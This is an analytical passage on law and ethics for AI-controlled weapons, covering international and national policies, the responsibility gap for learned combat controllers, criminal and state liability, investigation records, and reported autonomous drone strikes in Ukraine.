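Russia told the preparatory meeting in September that IHL already applies fully to weapons that use AI, and that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. It expects such weapons to reduce harm to civilians in war, and wants each state to decide how humans control them. The United States also considers existing law sufficient. Türkiye insisted that the experts' work should not become the basis for a binding treaty, and that nothing in the report should oblige anyone to share source code or training data.

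This position is right that the September deletions did not legalise anything, a point campaigners sometimes obscure. Article 51 still binds the parties to Additional Protocol I, and a state that sends out a CCA whose effects it cannot limit breaks the law.

The position's weakness is that the existing rules leave so much to each state. Two air forces could read Article 57 in good faith and reach opposite conclusions about whether 21 flights and a simulator are enough, or whether retraining calls for a new review. Austria argues for a treaty because, without legal clarity, a "myriad of national approaches" could undermine the law. It said the final report fell well below its expectations because a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute, and it warned that another round of discussion would not settle the remaining disputes.

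Since 2021 the ICRC has recommended a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It sees the deleted provisions on effects and predictability as a way to put the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks into practice. It also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and a rule that the rest may attack only objects that are military by nature, like tanks and warships. Its example of an object that is military only by use is a bus that carries soldiers for a day, and so becomes a lawful target, but is civilian again by the time the weapon strikes.

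In air combat, the last rule would improve predictability by removing one source of error. A fighter is military by nature, while an airliner chartered to carry troops is military only because of its current use, which no radar can measure. Software that may attack only fighters does not have to determine how an airliner is being used, though it could still mistake an airliner for a fighter.

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) criticises the weakened report for failing to reflect all the progress made but considers it a sufficient foundation for negotiations. During the November conference, the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) warned states to act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force.

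### American policy

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2012. Its January 2023 revision requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each attack, and a commander's judgement in choosing the mission, area and targets can be enough.

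The directive is more specific about testing than any of the UN drafts. Developers must show through realistic tests that a weapon will function as anticipated against an adversary who adapts and takes countermeasures. The weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions, or else break off or request further instructions. It must also be robust enough to minimise failures that could lead to an "unintended engagement", meaning the use of force against people or objects that the commander or operator did not intend to attack, or unacceptable harm to others nearby.

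By this standard, a learned controller does nothing wrong if it makes a bizarre turn and shoots down the right aircraft, but it fails if it hits a friendly fighter, even if it flew exactly as expected. The directive thus concentrates on predictable outcomes and lets the software achieve them in unexpected ways. This suits a fighter better than requiring foreseeable manoeuvres would, but it offers little to a wingman who has to fly alongside the aircraft.

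The 2023 directive also requires a weapon to be retested if machine learning changes how it operates, to confirm that it still works as intended and has kept its safety features. This requirement comes close to prohibiting aircraft that learn in flight.

Senior officials must also approve some autonomous weapons, first before formal development and again before fielding. The directive exempts several kinds, including weapons that have no fully autonomous mode and engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A CCA that fires only at aircraft a pilot has designated would be exempt, unless it also had a mode for choosing its own targets. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review when the military need is urgent.

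The department's leaders can withdraw the directive, and it depends on people who can carry out the tests. In 2025, Hegseth cut more than half the staff of the Pentagon's operational testing office, which left the 2023 requirements unchanged but made them harder to enforce.

### Britain and China

In its 2022 policy paper, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the British Ministry of Defence opposes weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". It wants that involvement throughout a weapon's life, from design to use. As in the American directive, the right amount depends on the circumstances. The two policies differ mostly in emphasis, since the British paper sets out principles and the American directive sets out a procedure of tests and approvals. In the UN talks, Britain wanted a weapon's behaviour to be explainable to the people who decide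 on its development and use.

China takes a different approach, which addresses learning directly but may prohibit very little. In a 2022 working paper for the UN talks, it proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons with five characteristics: lethality, a complete absence of human control, the impossibility of stopping the weapon once it has started, indiscriminate killing, and evolution, meaning that the weapon learns from its environment and expands its abilities beyond human expectations. If a weapon must have all five to be banned, as China appears to intend, the ban would not cover a CCA that learned in combat in ways nobody expected, provided that someone could recall it.

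### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Reliability was also part of a dispute in early 2026 between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and for fully autonomous weapons without human oversight. Varella reports that the Pentagon pressed the company to change those terms, and that the government designated it a "supply chain risk" when it declined.

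According to Varella, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained its position on weapons by saying that the most advanced AI models were "simply not reliable enough" for this use, and that nobody yet had the means to oversee such weapons well enough to keep civilians and soldiers safe. Reliability was not at issue in the surveillance half of the dispute, or in the question of whether a supplier may restrict what a military does with its product. Amodei's remark concerned general-purpose models like Claude, so it is not evidence about the much smaller networks that developers train to fly fighter aircraft.

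A few hours after the designation, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. According to Varella, the agreement's reported wording bars the use of OpenAI's models to direct autonomous weapons independently wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The 2023 directive calls for appropriate human judgement but not human approval of each attack, so it is uncertain how many weapons this clause would exclude. The Pentagon can also change the policy the clause depends on.

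## Who is responsible for a response that no one specified?

Suppose a commander sends a CCA to patrol over the sea, a few kilometres from a coastal town. A learned controller flies the aircraft and times its shots. The pilot of a crewed fighter designates an enemy bomber and gives the CCA 30 seconds to attack it. When an enemy missile approaches, the CCA escapes in a steep spiral towards the coast and fires at the bomber on the way down. The CCA's missile loses track of the bomber and hits the town, killing four people.

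Nothing malfunctioned, and the CCA stayed inside its permitted area. Its policy was frozen, and testers had run the same version through 30,000 simulated fights. It did not perform the spiral in any of them, although in 60 fights a missile came down on land for other reasons. Nobody ordered the spiral, wrote a rule for it or knew that the policy could produce it. Some philosophers believe such cases leave a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm and it would be unfair to hold any person responsible.

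### The argument for a gap

The argument has four steps:

1. People are to blame for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and knew, or could have known, the relevant facts.
2. When a learning machine does something that nobody specified, no person had that control or foresight.
3. The machine cannot be to blame either.
4. Therefore, no one is to blame.

Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in a 2004 paper, *The responsibility gap*. He argues that the operating manual for an ordinary machine transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator, because it describes what the machine will do. Someone who burns down a house while using a candle properly is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Nobody can write such a manual for a machine that keeps learning in use. One of his examples is an office lift that learns traffic patterns and one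 day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since delivery.

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applied the argument to war. In his main example, an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Blaming its programmers may be unfair, because they may have warned the buyers that it could attack the wrong targets, and a machine that learns from experience can make choices they neither predicted nor encouraged. Blaming the commander becomes less fair the more the machine chooses its own targets. Punishing the machine is pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them fully but understand too little to be responsible themselves.

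Sparrow adds the moral premise that a war can be just only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it. If no one can be, Sparrow concludes, using the weapon is wrong. In *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, Robillard (2017) sets out the argument in numbered premises in order to reject it.

### How much does a commander have to foresee?

The second step is the weakest. Nobody foresaw the spiral, but anyone who read the test report knew that this CCA put a missile on land about once in 500 fights. A drunk driver does not know which pedestrian the car will hit, or where, but is still to blame because that kind of danger was familiar.

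Matthias argues in a footnote that statistics about a machine, such as the share of lifts that work almost perfectly, do not help to settle who is responsible, because they do not guarantee that the machine will make no errors. But responsibility does not require such a guarantee. A gunner who fires beside a village, knowing how widely the shells scatter, can be to blame for the result even though he has no guarantee about where each shell will land.

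Sparrow accepts this reasoning for artillery, and allows that it may also apply to an autonomous weapon if autonomy means only that people cannot reliably predict what the weapon will do. His argument concerns machines that act on something like their own beliefs, desires and values, and revise them through experience. The CCA's frozen network does neither. If it differs from older weapons only in being unpredictable, then by Sparrow's reasoning the commander is responsible for using it. Matthias's argument also fits the CCA poorly, because it relies largely on machines that keep learning after delivery.

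The commander also had more control than the argument implies. The commander decided whether to launch the CCA and how close to the town it would patrol, despite being unable to steer it out of its spiral. Moving the patrol 50 kilometres out to sea might have removed the danger. This reply works only if the commander had a real choice. If a general ordered the patrol and set its route, much of the responsibility moves to the general.

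A defender of the responsibility gap can answer that this makes the commander responsible for taking a risk, not for four deaths. Suppose two commanders order identical patrols, and only one patrol kills people. If the risk was unreasonable, both commanders did wrong, and most legal systems would deal more harshly with the one whose patrol killed people, as they do with drunk drivers who kill someone. If the risk was reasonable, neither did wrong and the deaths were an accident.

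Matthias says that nobody is responsible when a remotely controlled Mars vehicle falls into a hole during a sandstorm, and that society bears the cost. Sparrow accepts that such accidents happen in war too, and objects only to weapons that typically make it impossible to hold anyone responsible. The frequency of 60 missiles in 30,000 fights therefore matters morally, because it helps us judge whether the commander took an unreasonable risk or merely had bad luck.

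A commander who chooses the more predictable weapon may still be to blame for the harm that follows. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, argues that refusing to use AI may also be wrong if AI could reasonably reduce harm to civilians. This would matter for CCAs if there were good evidence that they harm fewer civilians than crewed fighters, but no public test has shown this.

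Responsibility is harder to assign when several people each make a reasonable assumption. The testers report the 60 missiles in an appendix and assume that commanders will keep the aircraft away from towns. The commander assumes that the weapon lock prevents shots towards land. The engineers who built the lock assume that training has dealt with the problem. Together, these assumptions produce an unreasonable result, but it is difficult to blame any of these people for much.

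Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command can settle who is responsible. In this example, a senior officer could order one named person to check that the lock covers every danger in the test report. If that person fails to do so, it is easy to see who is at fault. If nobody gave the order, whoever set up the programme without it is at fault. The same confusion can occur with a rules-based aircraft, so it is not unique to learned behaviour.

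### Accepting responsibility in advance

In *A Moral Bind?* (2023), Taddeo and Blanchard propose permitting the use of an autonomous weapon only if a person accepts responsibility beforehand for actions that nobody could have predicted or intended. They call this a "moral gambit", because the person hopes that nothing unforeseen will happen but agrees to answer for it if it does.

This fits part of Sparrow's requirement well, that respect for an enemy demands that "someone should accept responsibility, or be capable of being held responsible". An officer who has accepted the gambit also cannot complain of being made a scapegoat without knowing it.

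A signature does not change what the officer knew or controlled, so it cannot create criminal guilt. The officer may also not have signed freely, if refusing would have ended their career. It would make more sense to ask for the signature of someone senior enough to reject the aircraft, such as the general who approves it for service.

People might want different things from a responsible person. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. Culpability concerns blame and punishment. Moral accountability concerns explaining events to those affected, and public accountability concerns explaining them to the public. Active responsibility is the duty to prevent harm. A general who accepts the gambit could explain the deaths to the families, resign and ground the aircraft without deserving prison.

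### Intent and knowledge in criminal law

IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* discusses legal scholar Neha Jain's survey of doctrines that might close the gap. Criminal law has the strictest requirements. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, generally requires both intent and knowledge. Under Article 30, a person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events".

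The pilot who designated the bomber meant to destroy a lawful target and had no reason to expect that a missile would hit the town. The commander may have known about the 60 missiles, but a one-in-500 outcome does not occur in the ordinary course of events. On these facts, neither committed a war crime under the Statute.

The case is harder if the commander knew of a much larger risk. Suppose that in tests with heavy jamming, a missile came down on land in 1,200 of 3,000 fights. The commander read these results, expected heavy jamming and launched anyway. Many national legal systems would call this reckless, meaning that the commander knowingly took an unjustified risk, even though a 40 per cent chance is far from certainty.

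International courts have disagreed about whether recklessness is enough. In 2003, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Stanislav Galić, who commanded the forces besieging Sarajevo, and held that "wilfully" attacking civilians includes doing so recklessly. An ICC chamber accepted a similar idea in 2007, but later chambers rejected it. In 2014, the ICC's appeals judges interpreted Article 30 of the Rome Statute as requiring "virtual certainty" that the consequence will follow. The states that negotiated the Statute dropped a draft paragraph on recklessness, which supports the judges' interpretation.

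Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, concludes that a commander whose weapon kills unforeseeably while out of contact is unlikely to face prosecution. That is probably right for the ICC. The "virtual certainty" standard also gives commanders a reason not to read test reports on learned weapons, since a commander who has not read the report is safer from prosecution than one who has. A recklessness standard would not entirely remove that incentive, because recklessness also depends on what the person knew. A negligence standard would remove it, because liability would depend on what a careful commander should have known, but it would treat carelessness as a war crime.

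National military law reaches further. American service members can face charges of dereliction of duty or of manslaughter through culpable negligence, neither of which requires an intention to kill. But military authorities rarely bring such charges over mistakes in combat. In 2015, the crew of an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, after mistaking it for another building, and killed 42 people. The military disciplined 16 people and charged none of them with a crime. Fatal mistakes by humans therefore often go unprosecuted too, and it would be misleading to compare the CCA with a war in which courts punish every such mistake.

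### Command responsibility

Article 28 of the Rome Statute seems more promising because it covers commanders who did not intend a crime. A military commander is criminally responsible for crimes by forces under the commander's effective control if the commander knew or should have known that the forces were committing or about to commit crimes, failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them, and so failed to exercise proper control. "Should have known" is a lower standard than the one in Article 30.

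The article assumes that the forces are human. It applies only if a subordinate commits a crime, and a crime generally requires intent and knowledge, which the CCA's network does not have. A commander also cannot punish a network or report it to a prosecutor. Treating the CCA as a subordinate would require a new rule and might encourage commanders to describe it as a disobedient soldier rather than as a weapon they chose to use.

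Article 28 still applies to the people around the aircraft. If a pilot repeatedly designated airliners and the commander ignored it, the commander could be guilty, whatever software fired the missiles.

Commanders should also know more after the first accident. Once investigators have reported the spiral, a commander who sends the same version past another town takes a known risk. Additional Protocol I already requires commanders to prevent breaches of its rules and report them where necessary. If air forces investigate such accidents and share the results, the responsibility gap should be narrower in later cases than it was for the first four victims.

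### The tester, the programmer and the company

The official who approved the CCA was further from the deaths but had more evidence. If that official reported the 60 missiles accurately, there is little to blame them for. If the official hid them, or approved the aircraft without running the required tests, national law might treat this as fraud or dereliction of duty. It would probably not be a war crime under the Statute, because a person who helps others commit a crime is generally liable only if they do so "for the purpose of facilitating" it.

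The same rule protects most programmers. A programmer who chose a poor reward or left dives near a coast out of the training scenarios may have been negligent, but did not mean to help anyone commit a crime. The rule would not protect a programmer who deliberately trained the controller to fire at civilians. Surprising behaviour can also have several causes, so it can be difficult to trace to one person's mistake.

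A company cannot be a defendant at the ICC, which tries only individuals. The families could sue the company for a defective product, but American law gives military suppliers strong protection. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court considered the death of a Marine helicopter pilot who had drowned after a crash because he could not open the escape hatch. It ruled that a supplier is not liable for a design defect in military equipment if three conditions hold:

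- The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
- The equipment met them.
- The supplier warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

A learned controller makes the first condition harder to apply. The Air Force may have specified that the CCA must survive a certain share of missile attacks, but nobody specified the spiral. The families could argue that the government cannot have approved behaviour it had never seen. The company could answer that the government approved the training method, the test standards and the frozen policy. If courts accepted that answer, a supplier would have more protection when the specification left more of the behaviour to training.

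A second protection covers combat. In July 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Relatives sued the United States and the makers of the ship's Aegis air defence system, claiming that the system was defective. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed both claims. The law that lets people sue the American government for negligence excludes combat activities in wartime, and the court held that the manufacturers were not liable either. Lower courts have since disagreed about how far this protection extends to other contractors.

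Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants companies to be liable for the weapons they build, and objects that the UN expert group's final report assigns them no responsibility. Liability would give the company, which understands the training best, a reason to look for faults. But the company does not choose where the aircraft fights. A rule that made it pay for every death might also discourage it from recording faults, unless the rule penalised missing records.

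### Can the state be responsible without a guilty person?

A state can be responsible under international law even if no individual is guilty. Under the general rules set out in 2001 by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, a state is responsible for conduct that international law attributes to it and that breaches one of its obligations. The conduct of its armed forces counts as its own, and Additional Protocol I requires states to pay compensation for violations where appropriate. Establishing a state's responsibility doesn't require finding out which officer made the mistake, or what anyone was thinking, unless the obligation itself depends on that.

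But the state still owes compensation only if it breached its obligations. Suppose the air force took every reasonable precaution and expected the patrol to cause 0.008 deaths (a one in 500 chance of four deaths). If destroying the bomber was important, the attack was probably lawful, in which case the state owes the families nothing under these rules. The gap in compensation is therefore wider than the gap in blame, because families can go uncompensated when no one broke the law.

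The state can also foresee, and plan for, deaths that will surprise everyone directly involved. A commander who sends one patrol with a one-in-500 risk of an accident has good reason to expect none. If the air force sends 1,000 such patrols, it should expect two accidents, and the chance of at least one is 86 per cent (1 − 0.998^1,000).

The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed that international law recognise "war torts". A tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can claim compensation. Crootof compares the need for war torts to the growth of modern tort law during the industrial revolution, when machines injured many people whom nobody had meant to harm. States would have to pay for certain harms in war, without proof that any individual was guilty of a crime. Some versions of the proposal would also cover harm from lawful attacks, including the four deaths in the town.

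Governments have occasionally made such payments voluntarily. In 1996, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian airliner's victims, without admitting legal liability. The rate was $300,000 for each wage-earning victim and $150,000 for each of the others.

At the higher rate, the eight deaths expected from 1,000 patrols would cost 2.4 million dollars, or 2,400 dollars per patrol. The cost per patrol is far less than the price of an air-to-air missile, so it would do little to make an air force more careful. A war tort would help the families and might force a state to publish what happened. But states would have to agree to it, and the ones that removed predictability from the UN text in September are unlikely to accept automatic payments. Most victims would also be citizens of an enemy state, and state immunity generally prevents that state's courts from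 hearing claims against a foreign army.

### What an investigator needs

All these forms of responsibility require someone to be able to reconstruct the event. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that people expect an account of what happened when something goes wrong, and that complex systems make it harder to say who was responsible. To reconstruct an event involving the CCA, an investigator would need records from the aircraft and from the people who built, tested and used it.

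| Record | What it can establish |
|---|---|
| Software version, including the exact weights | Whether the policy that flew was the one that testers approved |
| The policy's inputs and outputs at every step | What the aircraft did, and in response to what data |
| Raw radar and camera data | Whether those inputs matched what was really there |
| Orders, permissions and mode settings, with times | What people had authorised |
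| Logs of the safety monitor and weapon lock | Whether a limit failed, or nobody had set one |
| Test reports, briefings and messages | What each person knew beforehand |

A record of the policy's inputs takes up little space. If the policy receives 30 numbers of four bytes each, fifty times a second, a 40-minute mission produces about 14 megabytes. Raw sensor data take up far more. One uncompressed high-definition camera would produce about 450 gigabytes in the same time, so designers have to decide what to compress or discard. If they kept only the policy's inputs, an investigator could see that the software had classified an object as a bomber, but could not check whether it was an airliner.

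An investigator who had the policy's weights and inputs could reproduce the spiral. This would establish that the policy, rather than a broken control surface or an enemy who had taken over the aircraft, produced the manoeuvre. The investigator could also change the inputs one at a time. If the spiral appeared only when the missile came from the right and the bomber was below, engineers would know when to expect it again.

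They would still not know why the policy had learned the spiral. The reward for staying close to the bomber might have been too high, the practice opponents might never have followed an aircraft into a dive, or the simulator might have made steep dives look safer than they are. To test the first explanation, engineers could train ten new policies with the old reward and ten with a corrected one. If the spiral appeared in most of the first ten and none of the others, the reward would be a likely cause. This test requires a lot of computing, as well as the training software and scenarios, which the company may hold and refuse to share.

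A criminal court may not need to know why the controller responded as it did. It has to establish what the commander knew and intended, and the evidence for that is in briefings and messages. The cause matters more to a court hearing a claim that the company designed the controller badly, and to the engineers who have to prevent another accident.

Some of the evidence may be lost if the aircraft burns, sinks or crashes in enemy territory. The aircraft could transmit its records during the flight, but not while an enemy is jamming the link. Air forces also have a good reason to encrypt the policy, in case an enemy recovers it. Outside investigators then cannot read it without the cooperation of the air force, which may be the party under investigation.

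### The claim from Bakhmut

Two reported drone attacks in Ukraine show these problems in practice. In both, the learned part of the software reportedly recognised targets, so neither case is evidence about learned air-combat manoeuvres.

The account of the earlier attack comes mainly from one man, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns a Ukrainian drone company. He told *New Scientist* about a test near Bakhmut in 2024, and the magazine published the story on 10 June 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*, ten quadcopters flew to the front line in "Terminator Mode". Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports that they killed two Russian soldiers, but adds the condition "if true".

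Ukraine's government has not confirmed the test, and officially it does not use weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). Kokhanovskyy makes drones and may benefit from the publicity. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes him as saying that the drones had no video feed or other connection, so the death count must come from some other observation. Castellanos-Jankiewicz presents the deaths as an established fact, but this evidence is not strong enough to support that.

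Even if every detail is true, the test is a poor example of a responsibility gap. Kokhanovskyy said of the drones that "everything it sees will be killed". Whoever launched the drones on those terms did not know which soldiers would die, but expected and intended the drones to kill anyone they found in the area. If a drone had killed a civilian or a surrendering soldier there, the people who gave that instruction could hardly have called the death unforeseeable.

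### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

The evidence for the second case is better. On 6 July 2026, a Russian attack on a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia killed three civilians. РБК-Україна's *Росія вдарила по заправці у Запоріжжі, є загиблі і поранені* gave an early count of two dead and nine injured. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) names the dead as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48.

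The claim that a drone chose its own target comes from a *New York Times* investigation published on 24 August. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets out the evidence, largely from Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators. They say the drones, small winged aircraft called Molniya, carried cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator. The one that killed the three people flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. The investigators also found Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers inside the drones, with images of the terrain and code that showed what kinds of object the software had learned to recognise.

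On this account, an operator programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station, where the software was to pick out a target such as a propane tank. The drone failed to get past a nearby building and never reached a target. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) reports that it hit a wall and that the debris killed the three people.

| Claim | Support |
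|---|---|
| A strike at the petrol station killed three people | Reports from the day itself and later accounts |
| Similar drones carried Nvidia minicomputers | Reporters photographed the modules in two wrecks, and Nvidia identified them |
| The drones had no link to an operator | Ukrainian investigators, from the missing antennas and radio silence |
| The software had learned to recognise propane tanks | Ukrainian investigators, from the code |
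| The fatal drone was choosing its own target | An inference from the evidence above |

The inference is reasonable, but Ukraine is a party to the war and its investigators supplied most of the evidence. Meduza points out that the newspaper's article does not show the wreckage of the fatal drone. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, is suitably careful to write that experts "believe" these are the first deaths Russia has inflicted without a human in the loop.

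The deaths occurred when the drone hit a building on its way to the target. This was a failure of navigation or flight control, and does not appear to have involved a mistake in recognising targets. It is not public whether learned software or written rules steered the drone at that moment. A remotely piloted drone, or one following a fixed route, could have hit the same building.

If the Ukrainian account is correct, someone chose to send an explosive drone to a petrol station in a city. Unless the station's use made it a military target, this may have been a war crime in itself, because the Rome Statute prohibits intentionally directing attacks at civilian objects. Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks who intended the three deaths, since the operators "selected a target category, not a victim", but the same is true of people who shell a petrol station. Prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone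 intended the deaths, or explain which tank the software would have chosen. Russia is not a party to the Statute, but Ukraine is, and the ICC can try crimes committed on Ukrainian territory.

The families may also be able to seek compensation from Russia. The Council of Europe set up a Register of Damage for Ukraine in 2023 to record claims for harm caused by Russia's unlawful acts. To claim against the state, the families do not have to identify who launched the drone or establish whether it was autonomous.

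Castellanos-Jankiewicz also argues that when drones fly without a link in jammed areas, it becomes impossible to verify what they saw or targeted, even afterwards. This case suggests that "impossible" is too strong. Katola (2026) reports in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* that the recognition software in the wreckage was unencrypted and still readable. The code shows what the designers wanted the drone to detect, but not what its camera picked up in the last seconds. Investigators would need a recording from the flight to establish that, and Russian test reports to find out whether the developers knew that the drones had trouble avoiding buildings.

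The developers had some opportunity to learn this. Ukraine says that Russia had been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. Three days before the strike, *Росія масово використовує автономні дрони "Молния" зі штучним інтелектом у Запоріжжі* (Костенко, 2026) reported that Russian forces had begun using them on a large scale there. Yet if a drone transmits nothing, the people who launched it must observe the results some other way to learn that it hit the wrong building. Otherwise, they can keep launching such drones without learning how they fail, and Article 30 gives them little reason to find out.
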